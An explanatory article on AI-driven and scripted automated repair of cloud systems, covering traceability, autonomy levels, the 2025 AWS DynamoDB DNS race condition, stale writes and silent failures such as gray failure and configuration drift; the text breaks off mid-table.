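# Automated repair of computing infrastructure: keeping AI-driven changes traceable and detecting silent failures

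## How automated repair works and what it means to trace it

Automated remediation is the repair of a running computer system by software, without a person carrying out the change. The software may restart a service, alter a setting, or delete and rebuild a resource. Operators of large online services have long relied on scripts and rule-based controllers for this work. More recently they have begun to add agents, which are language-model-based systems that choose their next query or action and carry it out through tools. An engineer will eventually need to reconstruct a repair, whichever kind of software made it. Traceability is the ability to follow a change back to its actor, trigger and evidence, and forward to its effects.

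### A repair, step by step

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes a fault in a payment service. A new release keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program stalls while it tries to free some, payment calls slow down, and the checkout service sends them again. The extra traffic slows everything further, until the service misses its response-time target.

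Suppose an alert fires when the service's memory use passes 90% of its limit. Remediation software receives the alert, looks up the memory readings for each running copy, and finds that all of them have been climbing since the afternoon. It diagnoses a memory leak and selects a restart as the remedy. It restarts the copies one at a time so that customers can still pay, waits five minutes, checks that memory use and response times are back to normal, and closes the alert.

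These steps follow a loop from autonomic computing, the study of systems that manage themselves. The loop has four stages, monitor, analyse, plan and execute, which all use a shared store of knowledge. Newer descriptions divide it into more stages. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) has eight: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. At the approval stage, a policy determines whether a human must confirm the action. Verification means confirming that the system has recovered, not just that the restart command ran.

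In the payment example, the verification passes but the fault remains, because a restart empties the cache and leaves the release that fills it running. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release. Rolling it back removes the cause, but they count the recovery as complete only once the service's targets and the downstream queues are back in an acceptable state. If the software restarts the service every night instead, the engineers may see healthy response times for weeks while the fault remains. In Computer Weekly's *Why network automation is creating an observability paradox*, the data analyst Viktoriia Moskalets argues that every automatic repair "should leave a question behind for a human to answer later", or should not run at all.

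### Where the evidence comes from

A running system emits three main kinds of telemetry. Metrics are numbers sampled at intervals, such as memory in use or requests per second. Logs are time-stamped messages that a program writes as it runs. Request traces follow a single request through the services it passes and record how long it spent in each. They track requests, not changes to the system. A service-level objective (SLO) is a numerical target for service quality, such as 99.9% of payment requests succeeding.

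The control plane is the set of interfaces and services through which people and programs create, alter and delete infrastructure, and its audit log lists who called which operation, when, and with what result. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can manage a cloud through code libraries, a command line, a web portal or declared configuration, and that all four call the same provider interfaces. The audit log is therefore a good place to look for changes to cloud resources, but not for a script that logs in to a server and restarts a process there, because that involves no call to the cloud provider.

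Declared configuration, also known as infrastructure as code, is a file that describes the infrastructure an organisation wants. A tool such as Terraform works out the calls needed to make the existing infrastructure match the file. The same change can look very different in the file and in the audit log. When Yang and colleagues had agents switch a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud from the "standard" to the "spot" type, only one attribute changed in the Terraform file, but Terraform has to destroy the machine and create another to apply the change. An investigator who reads only the log sees a deletion and a creation, with no sign of what the change was intended to do.

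### State, origin and reason

Observability is how far someone can work out a system's state from its telemetry. It is easily confused with traceability. For example, on the morning after the payment service's restart, an engineer opens the memory graph and sees a long climb, a sudden drop at 03:12, and the start of another climb. The graph shows her the memory use for any minute of the night, but not who or what caused the drop. A restart by a scheduled script, an agent, or a colleague would have produced nearly the same line, as would the platform killing a process that had exceeded its memory limit. More frequent memory readings would make the graph more detailed but would not identify who or what was responsible.

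Some commercial tools now read both kinds of evidence. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how DevOps Agent, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), investigates a firewall that is blocking legitimate traffic. An alarm sends a notification, a small function signs and forwards the alarm's contents, and the agent then reads firewall logs, network flow logs, route tables, firewall policies and recent events from CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. The firewall's own logs and policies may be enough to establish that a deny list is dropping the traffic, but identifying who edited the list requires CloudTrail or a deployment history.

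Explanation concerns whether the stated reason for a change is correct, which a complete trail does not establish. The record of the payment restart might include the agent, the alert, the memory readings and a diagnosis of "leak in the payment library". Every entry could be authentic, but the diagnosis would still be wrong because the fault was in the new release's cache.

Tests suggest that such errors are common. On OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 failures with labelled causal steps, Zhao and colleagues report 76.0% accuracy when systems only had to name the right service. Accuracy fell to 61.5% when the answer also needed a verified causal path, and to 20.7% for the complete set of root causes. They also cite ORCA-bench, a set of on-call tasks on a live test system, where systems hallucinated the cause in up to 40% of cases. Researchers injected the faults in OpenRCA 2.0, and ORCA-bench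 uses a single testbed, so the rates in real incidents may well differ. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes a similar weakness in practice in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, reporting that language models excel at reading logs but still struggle to separate causation from correlation.

Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,300 practitioners by a company that sells monitoring software, found that 95% think it is important for AI tools to show their reasoning. Sources and query logic help an engineer check a diagnosis, but the reasoning is another claim she has to check.

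### Scripts, controllers and agents

A fixed script carries out the same steps whenever its condition holds. For example, it might restart a service whenever memory stays above 90% for five minutes. Because the logic is written in the script, an engineer who has the alert and the version that ran can work out why the restart happened, even months later. The weak point is the record of the run, because a script logs only what its author thought to log and may run under an account that other programs share.

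A controller repeatedly compares the declared state of a system with its actual state and acts on any difference, without needing an alert. Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running services in containers, works largely this way. If an engineer declares that five copies of the payment service should run, a controller starts another whenever one dies. To trace such an action, an engineer has to go back past the controller to the declaration. If the declaration is under version control, the edit has an author and a date, which many scripts don't provide. But the effect can appear days after the edit. For example, somebody lowers a memory limit on Monday, and the restarts begin on Thursday, when traffic rises. Controllers also override manual repairs. An engineer who changes a setting by hand may find the declared value back a minute later, and unless she knows about the controller, the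 reversal looks like a new fault.

With an agent, neither the steps nor the end state need be fixed in advance. Zhao and colleagues model each of its decisions, $d$, with a formula that has six inputs. With words in place of most of their symbols, the formula is

$$d \sim \pi(\text{observations}, \text{causes}, \text{dependencies}, \text{knowledge}, \text{tools}, \text{permissions})$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing. The observations are everything the agent has seen so far, the causes are the candidates it is still considering, and the dependencies are a map of which service relies on which. Its knowledge covers runbooks and past incidents, and its permissions include the policies it must obey. The decision may be a query, a test, an action, a call for human help, or a stop. If it is an action, it must belong to the set that the agent may take without a new human decision.

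The formula also shows why tracing is harder here. The symbol $\sim$ means that the decision is drawn from a probability distribution, so running the agent again on the same inputs may give a different action. To account for a past action, an investigator needs all six inputs as they stood at that moment, and several of them exist only briefly, inside the code that runs between calls to the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this code the "harness". It assembles the prompt, runs the tools, compresses the history, and reads and writes memory, and according to the paper it is where audit evidence is produced or lost. The same paper cites Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from groups of cooperating agents. Even with the log, the best of three initial methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases, though later methods may do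 better.

An advantage of agents over restart scripts, which form no hypotheses, is that an agent can write down its competing hypotheses and the evidence for each while it works. Whether that record is kept depends on the harness.

Many organisations will end up using both fixed rules and agents. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* recommends rules for known failures and agents for incidents whose diagnosis depends on context. This keeps much of the routine work easy to trace, provided the record also shows whether a rule or an agent handled each incident.

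### Five levels of authority

A system's skill at diagnosis is separate from how much it is allowed to change. A restart script has almost no diagnostic ability but full permission to restart, while a sophisticated diagnostic system may have no permission to change anything. Zhao and colleagues therefore grade each system by the strongest behaviour it performs without a new human decision. They applied this scale to 22 systems that use language models, based on what each system did when its developers evaluated it.

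| Level | What the system does | What people do | Systems in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores, classifies or ranks supplied data | Interpret the result and act | 0 |
| L1, copilot | Retrieves, summarises, explains, recommends | Select the evidence and carry out every action | 14 |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses and runs its own queries | Approve conclusions and all changes | 6 |
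| L3, supervised operator | Prepares a bounded action, or executes it after explicit approval | Authorise the action | 0 |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detects, investigates and executes reversible actions that people approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions | 2 |

The level affects what an audit log can show. When a copilot recommends a restart and an engineer types the command, the log records the engineer's name and nothing about the model. At L4, the log should identify the agent, and the human decision behind the action is a policy that someone approved, perhaps months earlier.

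Several of the 14 copilots look more autonomous than they are. In mABC, for example, specialised agents vote on a diagnosis, but they follow a fixed workflow and use evidence that someone else supplied. Only Nissist and STRATUS can make changes. Nissist executes the troubleshooting-guide steps that its tooling supports and hands the rest to the on-call engineer. Its evaluation was a study with 20 engineers and five incidents. STRATUS repairs faults in interactive test environments and can roll back its changes. Neither has evidence from a controlled comparison in production.

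The audit covers research literature up to August 2026 and excludes claims that appear only in marketing, so it provides little information about what companies run. It also omits some research, such as *AOI* (2026), which pairs a read-only component with another that makes changes behind a permission gate.

Commercial products already offer supervised operation, the level with no research system. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* describes a DevOps Agent feature that changes resources within built-in limits, which an operator's approval cannot override. AWS's developer blog describes a pipeline from alarm to deployed fix in which the only human step is approving a proposed code change. Other products let the customer choose the level. AWS Continuum, which repairs security weaknesses and was open only to pilot customers at launch, requires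 human sign-off at first and can later apply defined fixes by itself, according to The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security*. The monitoring company Middleware (2026) offers one mode that proposes a fix and another that applies it.

Almost all figures on how well these products work come from their sellers, and none of the claims below comes with an independent measurement. Middleware claims that its agent resolves more than 80% of production issues automatically, though its press release gives this figure once for customers' systems and once for its own. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, a co-founder of Komodor says that its agent handles "something like 30%" of cases alone and only informs a human. ResolveAI sells an agent that answers the on-call page first, but a company announcement in Business News This Week, *ResolveAI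 Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, reports that a single investigation by its new model has a 38.8% pass rate on hard incidents. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, Stevens (2026) quotes the president of NeuBird, another vendor, as saying that its agent can build and roll out a security patch within seconds, subject to the customer's approvals and gates.

Use of these tools appears to lag behind what vendors sell. Most organisations still have people check each step an agent takes, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Delta Air Lines, an AWS customer, runs its agents under human supervision. In the survey by Grafana Labs, 77% of respondents saw some value in AI that acts autonomously and 15% were sceptical of it, about three times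 the share who were sceptical of any other use. In a survey by Dynatrace, another monitoring vendor, 45% said the difficulty of defining when an agent needs human approval holds agent projects back, and 42% named limited real-time visibility to trace and troubleshoot an agent's behaviour.

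## When automation acts on outdated or false information

Automated remediation can do damage while staying within its permissions, because the information it acts on may be outdated or wrong. One of the best documented cases is the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, which began in the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. No AI agent was involved, and the programs that failed were conventional automation that AWS had built to keep DynamoDB reachable.

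The main source is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, added detail in a conference talk. Kazuya published a machine transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, and it may contain errors. The summary and the talk both come from AWS, whose own system failed, and outside engineers who have modelled the failure had to work from what AWS disclosed.

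### How DynamoDB lost its addresses

DNS translates the name of a service into the numerical addresses that computers connect to. In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which spread incoming requests across servers. The DNS records have to change whenever AWS adds capacity or equipment fails, so AWS automated the updates.

A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a plan that lists which of them should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans through Route 53, AWS's DNS service. The copies run independently in separate zones, so updates continue if one zone fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the endpoints, the names that customers connect to.

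The failure involved two of the three Enactors, here called A and B. The plan numbers are only illustrative.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, confirms that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts on its list.
2. A falls behind. Only one Enactor at a time can update an endpoint, and A repeatedly finds that another one holds the lock. After each failed attempt it waits before trying again.
3. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 145, passes the same check, and quickly applies the plan to every endpoint.
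4. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At about the same moment, A gets the lock for DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and applies plan 110 there, overwriting plan 145.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age, although the regional endpoint now uses it. The endpoint loses all its addresses.

A computer that looked up DynamoDB's name then received a valid DNS response with no error and no address in it.

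This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The lock stopped two Enactors from writing to one endpoint at once, but it did not prevent the fault because it did not check which plan was newer. Enactor A had also checked its plan's freshness before it got the lock, so the check did not account for the time it spent waiting.

According to Kazuya's transcript, the designers had considered that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, but judged this harmless because an Enactor would soon apply a newer plan again. They had not expected an Enactor to apply a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete. The clean-up treated old plans as unused. Both assumptions were reasonable as long as no Enactor fell far behind.

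Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, rebuilt a simplified version of the system and ran it through Spin, a tool that tries every possible order of steps. He specified that the system must never delete the active plan, and Spin found an order that breaks this rule with two Enactors and only four plans. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) adapts his model to another modelling language. In that version, the fault occurs when receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up are three separate steps, but not when they are combined into one indivisible step. Younas had no access to AWS's internal design, so the models show that the published sequence is possible, but not that the real code behaved exactly this way.

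After the outage, AWS built its own formal model and found no race condition in the original design. Later code changes had introduced the race, so a model made at the design stage would have missed it.

### Why the automation could not repair the damage

The Enactors constantly look for new plans, so one of them should have replaced the missing plan within moments, but none could apply any plan. According to Howard, every update also changes a rollback record, which points to the previously active plan so that an operator can return to it. Both changes belong to one transaction, so either both succeed or neither does. With the active plan deleted, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code could not handle this, so every update failed.

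*DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this was the real bug and that the race only exposed it. If somebody had deleted the active record by hand, the same outage would have followed. The article also criticizes AWS for never explaining why a missing record should stop an Enactor at all. Howard's talk supports part of the argument, since he said AWS would have recovered very quickly if the Enactors had kept running. The race removed the addresses, but the rollback defect accounts for most of the time they stayed missing. If AWS fixed only the race, another cause could still lead to the same long outage.

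| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, 19 October | The regional endpoint loses its addresses |
| 12:38 AM, 20 October | Engineers identify DynamoDB's DNS state as the cause |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key tools |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information |
| 2:40 AM | The last customers reconnect as stored DNS answers expire |

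This failure, unlike a silent one, set off hundreds of alarms for the responsible team alone, and the engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. The plans had long random identifiers that tired people found hard to tell apart. Many of the recovery tools also relied on the Enactor, so the engineers had to repair tools before using them.

*aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that all the mechanisms involved were meant to improve reliability: the redundant Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record. Each is sensible by itself, and a test of any one of them would probably have passed, because the fault lay in how they interacted.

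### Health checks that failed on healthy machines

The disruption continued after DNS was restored. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers and had lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to re-register so many servers at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. By 5:28 AM, new virtual machines were starting again, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed to communicate.

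This delay produced false readings in the Network Load Balancer, a service that distributes customers' traffic. Its health-check subsystem tests its nodes and removes unhealthy ones from DNS. According to AWS, the subsystem brought new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some checks failed even though the nodes and the servers behind them were healthy.

Faulty health checks began to give alternating results for working nodes. The automation removed a node from service when it failed a check and returned it when it passed the next. This switching put more load on the health-check subsystem, which slowed down and delayed further checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which takes a whole zone's capacity out of DNS. Customers saw connection errors where the remaining zones could not carry the traffic.

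Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers disabled the automatic failover, which restored the healthy capacity and resolved the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered. The load balancers ran without this protection against a real zone failure for about four and a half hours.

Enactor A's information had been true when A read it, but the failed health checks were misleading from the start, so reading them again a moment later would not reliably have helped. The number of failures could have raised suspicion. If each of 100 servers independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken, the chance that 20 are broken at once is practically zero. When 20 checks fail together, either the checker is faulty or the servers share a problem, such as a power cut. The count alone isn't enough to determine which, so the automation needs other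 evidence, such as whether the "unhealthy" servers are still completing customers' requests.

Two smaller failures on the same day had similar origins. In one, AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond, but not if it returned invalid data. During the outage it returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users.

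Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, replaces the machines in a cluster when their credentials expire. The credentials had in fact expired, but the repair relied on the outdated assumption that a new machine is always available. EC2 could not supply replacements, and the half-finished repairs left clusters unable to answer queries, some until 4:05 AM on 21 October.

### Checking the version at the moment of writing

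A well-known remedy for the stale overwrite is to repeat the freshness check as part of each write. The pseudocode below shows the flawed order first, then the safe one.

```
# One check at the start
if plan.version > active_version():
    for endpoint in endpoints:            # may take a long time
        write(endpoint, plan)

# A check with every write
for endpoint in endpoints:
    repeat:
        current = read(endpoint)
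        if plan.version <= current.version:
            skip to the next endpoint     # nothing newer to apply
        write_if(endpoint, plan, expected = current.version)
    until the write succeeds
```

The `write_if` operation prevents plan 110 from replacing plan 145, however long Enactor A is delayed. The DNS store compares the endpoint's version with the expected one and writes the plan only if they match, in one indivisible step. If B has already applied plan 145 when A reaches the regional endpoint with plan 110, A reads version 145 and moves on without writing. If B applies plan 145 between A's read and A's write, the versions no longer match and the store rejects A's write. A then reads again, finds 145, and moves on.

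Taking the lock before checking the version would also work, provided the lock cannot expire before the write. The Enactors' lock already relies on a conditional write. Every batch of updates begins by deleting the lock record, specifying the values the Enactor last read. If the record has changed since then, Route 53 rejects the whole batch. The same record could in principle hold a plan version too, though AWS's summary does not describe how the fix is coded.

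Separately, the clean-up must check that no endpoint uses a plan before deleting it, and the check and deletion must happen in the same transaction. Operators also need to be able to restore an older plan. A strict version check would block this, but they can reissue the plan's contents under a new version number.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists conditional writes that are already in wide use. Web servers support them through the If-Match header, Kubernetes through the resourceVersion field, and DynamoDB through condition expressions. Other AWS teams build their locks on DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team could not do this for its DNS automation, because that automation has to work when DynamoDB is down.

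A version check on the object being written can miss changes to other objects that the decision depended on. For example, one repair program might see that copy 2 of a database is healthy and delete copy 1, while another sees that copy 1 is healthy and deletes copy 2. Each program writes to a different object, so both version checks pass and both copies are lost. To prevent this, the system has to check the versions of everything a program read, not only the object it changes.

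Broader checks also block harmless actions. If an engineer adds a label to the payment service while a restart is pending, the service's version changes and the check blocks the restart, even though the reason for it still holds. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* compares freshness checks with a check of the condition that justifies the action, such as memory use still being above 90%. Checking the condition allows more valid repairs, but somebody has to choose the right condition, and a repair based on a wrong diagnosis can still meet it.

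### What AWS changed

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors in every region while engineers were still identifying the exact race condition. The DNS records stayed unchanged, so customers could still connect, but the automation could no longer add capacity. Engineers fixed the race condition and validated the fix by 22 October. They deployed it to a first region by 24 October and to all regions by 28 October, with the automation running again. AWS also promised more protections against applying incorrect plans.

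AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. The limit helps whether the servers or the checks are at fault, so the automation does not have to determine which. In a real zone failure, however, the limit may keep some broken capacity in service longer. For EC2, AWS planned new tests of the server-recovery process and a mechanism that limits incoming work based on queue length.

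Howard also described design changes that will take longer. AWS is dividing DynamoDB into separate cells, each with its own DNS automation, so that one bad update cannot affect a whole region. His team was also considering separate fast and slow lanes for DNS changes. Most new plans came from routine work that could have waited for hours, and with fewer plans the race condition would not have surfaced. However, a fast lane that engineers seldom use may not work in an emergency, and Howard left open whether to separate the lanes.

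### What carries over to agents

Like an Enactor, an agent reads the state of a system before writing to it. A long gap between check and write was unusual for an Enactor, but some gap is routine for an agent because the model has to run between tool calls.

Suppose an agent reads the payment service's configuration at 03:05, then studies logs. At 03:08 an engineer rolls back the faulty release. At 03:11 the agent raises the memory limit by submitting the whole configuration as it stood at 03:05, which reinstates the faulty release. *CoAgent* (2026) calls this a blind write, an operation that sets a value regardless of what it replaces. A version check would stop it only if the agent's tool sends the version along with the change.

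Agents have left such gaps in experiments. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated office tasks in areas such as banking, travel and messaging. They labelled the tasks by hand and found that in 56, something could change between a check and the action that relied on it. In the messaging tasks, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds. Merging the two tool calls into one cut the gap to 0.07 seconds, but rewriting the user's instructions to discourage the pattern reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. With all their defences combined, the share of executed runs containing the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. The main model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and none of the tasks involved infrastructure.

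Research on this problem is still sparse. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only two papers on it: *Mind the Gap* and a study of ten browser agents acting on web pages that could change after the agent had planned its next step.

Competing writers also cause problems in tests. *S-Bus* (2026) had four agents write to one shared value under a last-write-wins rule and found silent overwrites in all 20 trials. This set-up makes overwrites almost inevitable. The result shows that the agents did not coordinate on their own, but it does not show how often real repair agents would overwrite each other's changes.

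*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a gap in version checking that matters when one agent diagnoses a problem and another repairs it. A triage agent read a ticket and passed on its conclusion, and then the reporting agent changed the ticket. Because the triage agent had written nothing, the check that runs on writes never ran. This happened in 3% of the sessions with a read-only triage agent. The remedy is to pass on the versions the diagnosis relied on, so the system can check that they are still current before the repair.

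Unlike the Enactors, agents can use the reason for a rejection. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), agents edit shared files through a layer called STORM, which rejects a write if anything the agent read has since changed. The agent then receives the current file and a list of the differences, which it can use to make a new plan. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) instead tries to shorten the gap between observation and action by feeding new observations to a video game agent while it is still reasoning. An infrastructure agent could receive fresh telemetry in the same way, but it would still need the version check because something might change between its last observation and its write.

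The AWS outage involved rule-based automation, while the experiments tested agents in games, simulated offices and small shared workspaces, so the claim that agents could cause an outage like AWS's is an analogy. The analogy is strong for the stale overwrite, because that fault depends on when a program checks and writes, not on how it chooses its action. However, we can't use it to estimate how often agents would cause such a fault in production, where the platform may already reject stale writes.

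The analogy is weaker for false readings. A fixed rule that removes every node with a failed check will do so even when the check is wrong, while an agent could compare the result with customer traffic and identify that the checker might be at fault. None of these experiments tested whether agents would do so reliably. Agents would also use more kinds of evidence that could be wrong. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, lists gaps in monitoring, misleading signals, outdated runbook steps, and incident reports whose assumptions no longer hold.

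After the AWS outage, engineers gave the logs to Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, and asked it for the sequence of events. It identified a first failure at 6:49:33 UTC, but the deletion had happened at 6:48. Howard said the tool had found an effect, not the cause, although its timeline helped the engineers find the cause themselves.

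## How a harmful change stays hidden

A silent failure is harm, or a loss of protection, that sets off no alarm when it begins, unlike the DynamoDB outage, which set off hundreds. An alarm may come weeks later, or a customer may complain first, and by then engineers have many newer changes to search through. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark that plants faults in data pipelines for agents to find, includes a class of silent faults in which the values in a table shift, every data test still passes, and only a statistical check reveals the problem.

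An automated repair can cause a silent failure in five ways. It can mask the fault it was supposed to remove, use up a spare, leave the system different from its declared configuration, stop the monitoring from detecting problems, or produce a false report of success.

### A repair that masks its cause

Suppose the payment service runs as ten replicas, identical copies that share traffic evenly. Each has 1,000 MB of spare memory and leaks 50 MB an hour, so it runs out after 20 hours and the remediation software restarts it. Then a new release raises the leak to 500 MB an hour, so each replica lasts only two hours.

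During a restart, all requests sent to that replica fail for 5 seconds. The share of requests that fail is therefore

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{seconds lost per restart}}{\text{seconds between restarts of one replica}}$$

which is 5/72,000 before the release and 5/7,200 after it.

| | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Leak per replica | 50 MB an hour | 500 MB an hour |
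| Time between restarts of one replica | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Restarts a day, all ten replicas | 12 | 120 |
| Failed requests | 0.007% | 0.07% |
| Share of the failures that a 99.9% SLO allows | 7% | 69% |

The leak is ten times worse, but the service still meets its SLO. The memory alerts go to the remediation software, which restarts the replica, finds its memory normal, and closes the alert, so no alert reaches a person. The daily number of restarts would reveal the problem, but the software treats each restart as a separate, solved case.

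The service has meanwhile lost most of its safety margin. If the remediation software stops working, the engineers have at most two hours before a freshly restarted replica fills up, down from 20. The service misses its SLO once the leak passes 720 MB an hour. If the leak grows in proportion to traffic, a sale that brings in 50% more customers would raise it to 750 MB an hour. The alert would then fire during the sale, perhaps weeks after the release, and the engineers would probably suspect the extra traffic first.

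An average failure rate can also hide whether replicas fail at the same time. Ten replicas that start together and leak memory at the same rate will fill their memory at the same time. If the software restarted them all at once, customers would face twelve complete outages of 5 seconds every day, and the average failure rate would still be 0.07%.

### Gray failure

Users sometimes notice a fault that the system's own failure detector misses. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes such cases in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In the paper's model, an observer inside the system gathers information about its health, and a reactor carries out repairs based on what the observer finds. A gray failure occurs when at least one application or person using the system finds it unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy, so the observer's findings don't trigger a repair.

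In one Azure incident, a virtual machine lost most of its network traffic shortly after Azure migrated it. Azure's failure detector kept receiving the machine's heartbeats, regular signals that it is running, because an agent on the physical host forwarded them without using the virtual machine's external network. The detector registered a problem only when the user rebooted the machine, and then marked it healthy again. The machine's network counters had shown the drop in traffic all along, but the detector did not use them.

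Huang and colleagues give a memory leak as a typical example of how gray failure develops. At first the system absorbs the fault and nobody notices. Later some users get slow or failed requests while the observer still finds nothing wrong. Finally the system goes down, and the observer detects the failure too late.

A repair loop can repeat the middle of this sequence indefinitely. In another Azure incident, a storage server was running short of capacity, but a bug in the resource reports hid the shortage from the storage manager. The manager kept sending the server new data until it crashed, then treated the crash as an ordinary one and rebooted the server. The server then appeared healthy, received more data, and crashed again.

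The leaking payment service follows the same pattern. The detector correctly reports that memory is full before a restart and normal afterwards. Neither reading shows that customers' payments failed in between or that the same thing happened two hours earlier, and reading the same two values more often would not help.

*Gray Failure* reports that, in its authors' experience, gray failure causes most cloud incidents, but it gives no count. Its cases are from 2017 or earlier, though Li and Huang (2024) made the same argument with case studies from Azure in a conference talk of the same title.

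### Lost redundancy

A failure detector eventually picked up the storage server's reboot loop, classified the server as beyond repair, and took it out of service. This reduced the total storage available, and a further flaw in how the system copied data made the loss worse. The remaining servers had to take on more data. Some of them also ran short of capacity, crashed repeatedly, and were taken out of service in the same way, so the failure spread through the system.

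Removing a server that keeps crashing is a sensible rule, and users may not notice the first few removals because the other servers take over the work. But each removal leaves less spare capacity to absorb the next one.

A failover can have the same effect on a smaller scale. A repair program finds that the main copy of a database has stopped responding, switches traffic to the standby copy, and closes the incident. Customers can pay again, but if nobody builds a new standby, the next fault will take the database down. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, independently of the other. Running on one copy instead of two raises the chance of losing the database that month from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, but response times and error rates look the same.

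Systems that tolerate faulty parts without identifying them face a slower version of this problem. Huang and colleagues warn that operators may never replace these parts, so faulty parts can accumulate until there are more than the system can tolerate.

Spare parts can also provide less protection than their number suggests. In a data-centre network, traffic normally moves to another path when a core switch stops working. If a switch only drops packets now and then, the routing software usually leaves traffic on it. A request that needs answers from many servers is then likely to cross the faulty switch at least once. With $n$ core switches and $m$ servers to contact, the probability is

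$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m$$

With 4 switches and 10 servers, one faulty switch can delay about 94% of requests. Adding switches helps when one stops completely, but it can make the service worse when one fails only partly, because more switches mean more chances that one is faulty.

### Drift

Drift is a difference between a system's declared configuration and its actual one. An agent can create drift by making a correct repair in the wrong place.

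Suppose an agent stops a payment service from crashing by calling the control plane directly to raise its memory limit from 2 GB to 4 GB. The Terraform file still contains the old limit. Three weeks later, an engineer applies the file to add a network rule, which also resets the limit to 2 GB, and the crashes return. Terraform lists its planned changes beforehand, so a careful engineer could have caught the reset, but it is easy to miss among dozens of other changes. The audit log shows the engineer's deployment just before the crashes and the agent's change three weeks earlier.

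A controller would have reversed the agent's change within minutes. That would have been inconvenient, but the engineers would have learned about the conflict while they still remembered the incident. Terraform compares the written configuration with the live infrastructure only when somebody runs it, so the difference can last for months.

Some drift has no symptoms. For example, an agent may open a firewall port to query a database during an investigation, then finish without closing it. The service works just as well with the port open, so users have no reason to complain, and the change may go unnoticed until an intruder uses the port.

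### A monitor that the change blinds

A repair can also interfere with the measurements that would reveal its effects. Suppose an agent redeploys the payment service under the name "payments-v2". The existing alert fires when more than 1% of requests to "payments" fail. No requests now carry that name, so the alert rule has no data. In many monitoring tools, a rule with no data doesn't fire unless somebody has configured it to. The new service could therefore reject every payment without triggering the alert.

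Some repairs deliberately reduce logging and metrics. This is a reasonable emergency measure when a server is overloaded, because writing logs and sending metrics use some of its capacity. But it also lowers the number of recorded errors, whether or not fewer errors occur.

Agents can misread such gaps. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations by AI agents of faults that researchers had planted in a test system. For one agent framework, ThinkDepth.ai, they examined every case in which the agent blamed the wrong service. The agent had interpreted silence, a flat line or missing data as a sign of health in 44.2% of 104 such failures with the model Qwen3.5-plus, and in 30.0% of 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These percentages cover only failed investigations, so they do not show how often agents make this mistake overall. Still, letting an agent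 check its own repair seems risky, because an agent that has accidentally cut off a service's metrics may take the absence of errors as confirmation that the repair worked.

### Reports of success

When a program asks the control plane to restart a service, the response describes what happened to the request, not how the restart affected customers. Many operations also continue after the response arrives. In Kubernetes, for example, a request to change a service succeeds once the platform stores the new configuration, before any new copy of the service starts. The new copies may then crash if the configuration contains an error.

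Later messages provide more information, but each leaves something open.

| Message after a restart | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request accepted | The request was valid and the caller had permission | The restart may fail |
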